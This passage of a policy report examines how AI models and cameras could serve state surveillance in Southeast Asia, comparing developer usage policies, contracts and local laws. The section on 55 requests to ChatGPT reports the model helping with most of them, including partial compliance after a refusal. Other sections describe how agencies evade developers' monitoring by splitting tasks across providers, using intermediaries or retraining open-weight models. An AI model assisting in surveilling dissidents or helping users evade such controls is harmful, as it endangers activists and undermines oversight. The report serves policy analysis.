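The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, with Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| Developer | Facial recognition | Tracking individuals | Monitoring dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No live identification in public places, no face databases without consent | No monitoring or profiling with private or sensitive data without authorisation | No interference with human rights; police and intelligence agencies need approval |
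| Anthropic | No use for tracking people | None without the person's consent, including in police investigations | No unmasking of anonymous users to surveil or intimidate them, no picking out posts for a government to censor |
| Google | No use of biometrics without legally required consent | None without the person's consent | No specific rule |

Read literally, Anthropic's and Google's rules would stop police using the companies' models, Claude and Gemini, to follow a suspect around Kuala Lumpur, because police rarely have the consent of the people they are looking for. Google's rule on faces is weaker because it depends on local law, and Malaysia's data protection law, which exempts government agencies, may not require police to get consent.

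Anthropic gives the most detail about political surveillance, but it still permits aggregated or anonymised analysis. A ministry could ask Claude to analyse people's posts to find which province is angriest about fuel prices, as long as it did not use the answer to target individuals. But the same posts can also be used to target individuals, and the ministry already has the names of the people who wrote them.

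Meta removed six prohibitions from the worldwide terms for its own AI assistant, including bans on predictive policing and on collecting faces from CCTV footage to build recognition databases, according to Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*. The six had followed the wording of the EU's AI Act, which still binds companies in Europe. For its downloadable models, Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to collect or infer sensitive personal information without legally required consent. A government can meet that condition fairly easily if it writes the law.

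The Chinese developer DeepSeek set no such conditions for R1, one of the models that Chinese police teams reportedly tried. It released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses, so a police agency can use R1 to look for protesters without breaking the licence.

### Exceptions for governments

Google allows exceptions where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI decides case by case whether to accept police, intelligence and national security work. In late 2025 it required approval only for national security and intelligence purposes, and it added police within the past few weeks.

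In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, or retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights. In a hybrid regime, the government has a large say in what counts as authorised and lawful. A Thai police unit could truthfully say that Thai law requires it to investigate insults to the monarchy and gives nobody a right to make them.

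OpenAI could still refuse, because it also considers human rights and the strength of independent oversight. But it gives priority to the United States and its allies, and accepts that some allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". Thailand and the Philippines are American treaty allies.

### Fifty-five plain requests to ChatGPT

Developers first enforce their rules by training the model to refuse some requests. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), Hussain and Nicholas Vincent, both at Simon Fraser University in Canada, tested this by sending ChatGPT 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. They used the public website without logging in and marked every reply by hand. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests. An automated classifier produced a similar result, classifying 57 percent of the replies as doing what the request asked.

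ChatGPT helped with all four requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, and with six of the seven about physical infrastructure, such as planning a network of street cameras. It helped with four of the eleven about disinformation and censorship, and with two of the seven about automated systems that score people or raise alerts with little human review. These groups are too small to show which kinds of request OpenAI has best trained ChatGPT to refuse.

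Hussain and Vincent point out that the 60 percent rate describes only their own set of requests. They chose the requests to cover many kinds of surveillance and did not try to build a representative sample, so the rate is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT would help a police agency.

Many of the tasks also have lawful uses. An airport may want facial recognition on several cameras, and a haulage company may want to know if its drivers are falling asleep. ChatGPT wrote one program that records a Telegram group and ranks its most influential members, which a researcher studying extremists might also want. If ChatGPT refused every task on the list, it would frustrate these customers and delay an interior ministry with its own programmers by perhaps a few weeks.

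Some refusals achieved little. When the researchers asked about a government tool for suppressing protests, ChatGPT declined to explain how to identify dissidents, but then described how a state could combine cameras, phone records and social media to find the organisers. The description was general, though, and an official who buys such systems would have learned little from it.

These were mostly requests for designs, methods and code. An agency's requests to read posts in bulk give a model even less reason to refuse, because each contains only a post and a question, such as whether the writer is inviting people to gather. A newspaper or a city official planning bus diversions might ask the same question.

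### Detecting and banning accounts

A developer can look at an account's whole history, which reveals more than any one request. A customer who submits a million posts in Khmer and asks the same question about each is easy to notice, but could be a marketing company. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes using both automated systems and human review to find misuse. The Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed were easier to recognise than most because the users had told ChatGPT what the work was for.

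An agency can also split the work between companies. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages. One developer might see a translation job and another might see a request to tidy up some code, with nothing in either to suggest a police operation.

When customers use a model through a cloud company, the model's developer may not see any of their activity. Meta states that it does not receive these customers' prompts or the model's replies, according to ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' terms. This protects businesses' secrets, but it means only the cloud company can notice misuse.

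A developer that finds a customer breaking its rules can close the account. Anthropic can also warn the customer or limit its access first. Losing an account would disrupt a ministry that had built its system around one model, because its staff would have to connect another model and test it in their own languages. An officer who only pastes posts into a chatbot can register again the next day. Anthropic forbids banned users from opening new accounts, but it can enforce this only if it knows who they are.

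### Who is the customer?

Under a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic can require some Claude users to submit a government identity document and a selfie, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The check makes it harder for a banned user to return under a false name. It works less well against police, because their own government issues the identity documents and could give them false ones. An officer can also pass with his real documents, since the check doesn't show what he plans to do with Claude.

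Checks on organisations are more promising. A company now needs OpenAI's approval to give others direct access to OpenAI's models. ConductAtlas found that in September 2026 Meta barred developers from reselling access to its Llama service through intermediaries. Both rules make it harder for an agency to conceal its identity by using a middleman, as buyers of spyware in Indonesia did through brokers in Singapore. But an agency can still hire a local software firm with an ordinary account and a plausible line of business.

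Identity checks also have a drawback for the people they are meant to protect. A Thai activist who uses Claude to draft a petition may not want a foreign company to hold a scan of her face, particularly if she thinks a court could demand it.

### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

A contract can forbid particular uses and let the developer check compliance and end the service. The best-documented dispute over such terms took place in the United States. Law enforcement agencies there, including the FBI, had already felt restricted by Anthropic's surveillance rules, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*.

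Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the US defence department, told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept those terms.

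Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February to drop the clause. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law had not caught up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life on a huge scale. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the clause would not have protected anyone in Southeast Asia from American surveillance.

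On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the original designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model could shut down during a military operation.

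On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the US Department of War soon after Anthropic refused. *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists mass domestic surveillance among the uses OpenAI rules out. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, where it can run software to detect misuse, and it can end the contract. These controls offer more protection than a written promise alone, but the agreement's wording is less reassuring. It bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws", and EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that the government reads such phrases loosely. Tech Policy Press' *Five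 Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* points out that the government considers some mass surveillance of Americans legal.

Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google accepted "all lawful use" of its AI by the Pentagon in April. The contract states that the parties do not intend the system for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. But eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, citing The Information, reports that Google cannot veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. A developer under those terms could object to a surveillance programme but would have trouble stopping it.

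Southeast Asian ministries do not have the Pentagon's power over American developers, but they could also ask them to allow "any lawful use" of their models. That phrase covers much more in a country where people go to prison for mocking the royal family or complaining about rice prices. A company that has accepted it from the US government would also find it awkward to refuse the Thai government.

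### Models that run out of sight

Developers lose nearly all these controls when they publish a model's weights, because an agency that downloads the model has no account for them to watch or close. The model may still refuse some requests, but the agency's engineers can retrain it to comply or download a version that someone else has already altered.

The licence still applies in principle. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* asks people to report violations through a web page or by e-mail. For that to work, someone outside the ministry would have to discover which model it was using. Meta would then have to persuade a court, possibly in the government's own country, to act against that government.

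Agencies give up little quality by using open-weight models. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the leading closed models. If he is right, an agency that a developer cuts off can switch to an open-weight model and fall only a few months behind.

The gap may be wider for some police work, because a model can catch up in mathematics and programming while still reading Lao badly. A ministry with few engineers might also prefer to rent a closed model for as long as its developer allows.

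### Does monitoring need the best model?

Sorting posts by topic or mood probably does not require the best models. Hussain and Vincent cite earlier research in which the 2020 model GPT-3 could classify text accurately enough for many practical tasks after seeing only a few examples. That research did not test Burmese slang, but the best open-weight models have improved in the region's languages too. One of them matched GPT-5 on the Burmese tests, and two were among the best at identifying people from interviews.

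A stronger model helps interpret coded speech, analyse long videos and conduct investigations that draw on several databases. But an older model is enough for an agency that only wants to make an example of a few critics.

Developers of closed models can do more to expose surveillance than to prevent it. OpenAI's bans probably did not end the Chinese monitoring projects, but OpenAI revealed them to the public in its reports. Stricter enforcement could reduce that benefit by pushing agencies towards models whose use outsiders cannot observe. Looser enforcement would leave agencies with a better tool and its developer's support. Enforcement still seems worth the loss of visibility when an agency has few engineers, because it would need time and money to run its own model. A ban does little to hinder an agency that already has a capable open-weight model and the staff to run it.

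A company that publishes its model's weights has to decide before release how to limit the model's use for surveillance. It could leave out the abilities a monitoring agency needs most, but in Cambodia the main one is working well in Khmer, which students, doctors and shopkeepers also need.

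## What can the buying countries' own laws and institutions prevent?

A country's own laws apply to the officer who runs a search, whoever made the software. They can cover a downloaded model, a Chinese camera and a register that local clerks typed in. Their weakness is that the government whose police they restrict usually drafts them and appoints the regulator, and it may also influence the judges.

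In a closed autocracy, that weakness is close to total. Nobody could stop Myanmar's generals from suspending the rule that required court orders for surveillance. In a hybrid regime, some people outside the government still have useful powers. An opposition lawmaker made the documents on Thailand's "Cyber Team" public, and Malaysian journalists can question a mayor about who sees the footage. Parties that lose national elections may also run a state or city that owns cameras. According to Malaysia's National Digital Department, the country's Data Sharing Act 2025 binds only federal bodies, so it does not oblige an opposition-run state such as Kelantan to share its records. But institutions in hybrid regimes do not always side with citizens. Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the party that had won the most seats in the 2023 election.

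### Are the police exempt?

Data protection laws let people see the information an organisation holds about them, correct it and object to its use. Most countries in the region have passed or drafted such a law, but the five compared below all make broad exceptions for the police.

| Country | Law | Police and security agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Act of 2010 | Exempt, like the rest of the federal and state governments |
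| Thailand | Act of 2019 | Exempt when they protect state security or public safety |
| Indonesia | Law of 2022 | Covered, but people lose several rights against them |
| Philippines | Act of 2012, camera rules of 2024 | Camera rules exempt "lawful surveillance" |
| Cambodia | Draft | Exempt, like other public authorities doing their jobs |

DFDL's *Malaysia*, a law firm's briefing, confirms that Malaysia's exemption covers the whole government. The Data Sharing Act, which covers the police and the armed forces according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia Parliament passes Data Sharing Bill 2024*, fills a small part of the gap. Federal agencies that exchange data must record what they share and report leaks to a senior official, according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). This may help against careless handling, but the official works for the same government,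 and the person whose data was shared may never find out.

Thailand could widen the exemption in its data protection law. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Proposes Significant Amendments to the Personal Data Protection Act* (2026) describes a bill that would add anti-corruption work to the exempt activities, which already include protecting national security and public safety, preventing money laundering, forensic science and cybersecurity. Investigating corrupt officials is a good cause, but Thai governments have often used corruption cases against rivals.

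Indonesia's *Law Number 27 of 2022 on Personal Data Protection* (2022) looks stronger because it applies to public bodies, including the executive and the courts. But when data serve national defence and security, people can no longer stop the processing, obtain their data or object to an automated decision. The law does not define "national defence and security", and the Constitutional Court rejected a citizen's challenge to this in April 2023, according to HHP Law Firm's *Clarification of certain provisions of the PDP Law* (2023). The court reasoned that the state would process such data only to protect the public and in line with existing law, but this assumes the good behaviour that the applicant wanted the law to guarantee.

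The Philippine rules are the most detailed. Under the National Privacy Commission's *NPC Circular No. 2024-02* (2024), anyone who runs cameras in public places must log access to the footage, set a retention period and assess the privacy risks, including those of facial recognition. Police doing lawful surveillance are exempt, though the constitution and other surveillance laws still bind them. To request a shopping mall's footage, police must give the mall a written statement showing that the request is lawful. The commission can also write rules for police equipment. Its 2025 guidelines on body-worn cameras apply to law enforcement and limit how long footage is kept and who can access it, according to MLex's *Philippines issues guidelines on body-worn camera data processing* (2025).

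Cambodia's *Draft Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025) would make the telecoms ministry the regulator and let it see any personal data it needs for its duties. The draft also treats processing publicly accessible data as a task in the public interest. A private contractor that collected Facebook posts for the police could therefore claim a legal basis, even without the police's own exemption. The final text may differ, since Agence Kampuchea Presse reported that the ministry was still gathering comments in August 2026, at a workshop co-chaired by an EU official.

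### AI rules with the same gap

Malaysia is preparing a law specifically on AI. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* (2026) summarises the July 2026 consultation paper, which proposes banning AI systems intended to cause harm and requiring risk assessments, human oversight and monitoring for high-risk ones. The proposed law would exempt systems used "solely for national defence or security".

The word "solely" could affect whether the law covers Kuala Lumpur's camera network. The cameras help police find thieves and illegal photographers, so a lawyer could argue that it does. The government could reply that the police have a security function. Ainuddin Wahid Abdul Wahab, a professor at Universiti Malaya, warns that a loosely defined exemption could shield facial recognition from oversight (*Prof. Ainuddin in The Star*, 2026, a page from his research centre).

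The proposed definition of harm covers death, injury, breaches of written law and the unlawful loss of a constitutional liberty. Someone who stays away from a rally because of the cameras would have to prove that the cameras had unlawfully deprived her of a liberty, which is hard when nobody ordered her to stay at home.

Malaysia's government expects to introduce the bill in early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). If the country votes that August, the new authority may not be operating by then. In November the digital minister told parliament that the bill would create a system for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). His examples concerned chatbots and children. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found that Malaysia still has no AI-specific rules for criminal proceedings.

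Vietnam's recent legislation limits citizens more than the state. Its new Cybersecurity Law, due to take effect in July 2026, forbids people to use AI for acts such as spreading propaganda against the state. As Tilleke & Gibbins explain, the law also makes the public security ministry responsible for linking IP addresses to users and verifying who registers accounts.

ASEAN's 2024 guide to AI governance and ethics recommends transparency, fairness, human oversight and protection of privacy. It is written mainly for organisations developing commercial AI, and it is voluntary, so a citizen cannot sue a police force for ignoring it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wants ASEAN and other regional groups to agree on principles for biometric surveillance. Such principles would give opposition parties and campaigners a standard to cite, but ASEAN decides by consensus, so members such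 as Vietnam, Laos and Myanmar could block them.

### An activist takes the maker of Pegasus to court

Jatupat Boonpattararaksa, a Thai pro-democracy activist, tried to use the courts after Pegasus spyware infected his phone three times in June and July 2021. Eight targets had already filed a joint suit against the spyware's maker, NSO Group, but the Civil Court told them to file separately because their circumstances differed. Two others tried to sue nine government agencies in the Administrative Court, which said it had no jurisdiction, Prachatai reported.

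Jatupat sued NSO alone in July 2023. According to Amnesty International, he asked for 2.5 million baht (about $72,000) and wanted NSO to stop the hacking, give him access to the data taken from his phone, and delete that data. The Civil Court dismissed the case on 21 November 2024 for lack of evidence that Pegasus had infected the phone.

iLaw's *Thai Court Dismisses Spyware Case Against NSO Group, Citing Insufficient Evidence* explains what went wrong. Jatupat submitted 61 documents. One was a warning from Apple that state-sponsored attackers had targeted him, but the court found discrepancies in it and did not believe he had received it. Another was a letter from the Citizen Lab confirming the infection. The court treated the letter as hearsay because it did not describe the forensic method and nobody from the lab testified. The lab's researcher had refused to appear, fearing that he would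 have to reveal how the lab detects Pegasus. If NSO learned the method, it could change the spyware to avoid detection.

The judges had a reasonable point, since a defendant should be able to challenge the evidence against it. But under this rule, victims can prove the infection only by exposing the method that other victims need. A court could reduce the problem by hearing the technical evidence in private or appointing its own expert. WhatsApp had an easier task when it sued NSO in California, because the attacks had passed through its own servers and it held the records. It won a ruling on liability a month after Jatupat lost.

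People targeted with cameras or language models would have an even harder time in court. Spyware leaves traces on the victim's phone, but a face search leaves them only on the police's computers. Unless the law requires the police to record each search and disclose that record to a court, the person has no evidence to bring to a judge.

### Singapore's promise about contact tracing

Public pressure has sometimes worked where lawsuits have not. TraceTogether, a phone app and wearable token, recorded who had been near whom in Singapore. In 2020 the government promised to use the data only to trace coronavirus infections. In January 2021 a minister, answering a ruling party lawmaker's question in parliament, said the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case.

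The admission angered many Singaporeans, including people who had defended the app. Within a month parliament passed a law limiting police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and rape. Officials who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. The ruling party held a huge majority, so the opposition could not have forced the change.

The government probably gave way because it needed people to carry the token. Almost four in five residents were using the system, which would have stopped working if many of them had left the token at home. Street cameras don't depend on such cooperation. People in Kuala Lumpur who object to face scanning can complain or vote, but they cannot easily opt out. Opponents of a camera network therefore have the most leverage before it is installed, when a legislature can still refuse to fund it.

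### Limits that police would notice

Requiring a warrant for face searches would do most to restore the human work that automation removes. Suppose a judge spends 20 minutes on each name the police want to add to a watchlist. Approving 50 names would take about two working days, while approving the 50,000 political targets reported in Myanmar would take one judge about eight years. The police could still look for a murderer but not for everyone who had signed a petition. The law would need to define the offences that justify a search, and judges would have to be willing to refuse requests.

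Buying countries could model their laws on the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must apply within 24 hours and delete the results if refused. Under these rules, Kuala Lumpur's police could not use live recognition to catch illegal photographers.

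The EU rules have gaps too. They are looser for searches of recorded footage, and they don't apply to systems used only for national security. Hungary, which V-Dem has classed as an electoral autocracy, passed a law in March 2025 allowing police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including the Budapest Pride march. Lawyers argued that this broke EU law, and tens of thousands of people marched that June despite the ban.

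Deleting footage quickly would protect people who attend protests that the police ignore at the time. Kuala Lumpur's system can keep data for 60 days, so the police could decide three weeks after a rally to identify everyone who attended. If they had to delete footage after seven days unless it showed a suspected crime, they would lose that option. The rule would also have to cover the names, times and places that the software extracts, because a list of who attended takes up far less space than the video and is more useful.

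Separate databases would make it harder to turn records collected for pensions or vaccinations into a watchlist. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung recommends a barrier between welfare and security biometrics, with penalties for breaking it. The population registry could then answer a police query about one named suspect but refuse to hand over a copy of the whole register. Myanmar's military connected its register to phone, hotel and travel records. Keeping such records separate might not stop a later government from linking them, but it would make linking them take more work.

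Publishing surveillance contracts would let legislators and journalists see what a system can do before it is switched on. The contracts would need to state the price, supplier, functions, error rates and maintenance costs. Thailand has moved away from this kind of openness. In November 2025, Tilleke & Gibbins reports, its finance ministry allowed agencies to skip competitive bidding when buying goods and services to counter cyber or military threats to a state agency or the country. A disclosure rule should also cover donated equipment, such as Phnom Penh's new police cameras.

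An independent audit could check whether the police obey the other limits. The system would record who ran each search, on whom and why, and auditors from outside the interior ministry would examine the records. They could search the log for the name of every opposition lawmaker, journalist and union leader and ask the police to justify each match. They would need the power to enter police premises without notice and a budget the government could not cut after an embarrassing report.

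These limits restrict cameras more effectively than language models. A ministry can copy public posts without a warrant and run an open-weight model on its own computers without signing a contract. An auditor could still inspect those computers, but only if the law covered them and someone knew they existed.

### What governments say they need

Governments have serious reasons for wanting these powers. Bombings in Bali killed 202 people in 2002, and militants linked to Islamic State held part of the Philippine city of Marawi for five months in 2017. Police chasing a bomber cannot wait two days for a judge's approval. Online scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar defraud people around the world, and some of their workers are victims of trafficking. Cambodia's parliament passed a law against online scams in March 2026, with all 112 lawmakers present voting for it, according to Agence Kampuchea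 Presse's *National Assembly Passes Anti-Online Fraud Law Unanimously* (2026).

The EU's 24-hour rule deals with that emergency without exempting the police from approval altogether. Scam investigations usually start with a victim, a bank account or a phone number, so the police have something specific to show a judge. Singapore's law let police use contact tracing data in terrorism and murder cases but not for minor offences. Police also have good reason to keep the names on a watchlist secret, but they could publish how many names it holds, how many searches they ran and how many alerts were wrong.

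The main conflict is over suspects the police have not yet identified. A warrant for a named person cannot help an intelligence agency that wants to scan millions of messages for signs of an attack. Governments can argue that if they wait for a name, they will act too late. But broad scanning produces the most false positives and is the easiest kind of surveillance for an interior ministry to turn on the opposition. A law could allow broad scanning for a specific threat and a fixed period, with a court deciding on any extension.

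International standards allow such powers but not a complete exemption. *Comments on Cambodia Draft Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025), from ICNL, a non-profit that advises on civil society law, cites the UN Human Rights Committee's position that the law must regulate personal data banks held by public authorities as well as those held by private bodies. Cambodia could meet that standard and still investigate scams if it replaced its exemption for public authorities with one for specific investigations.
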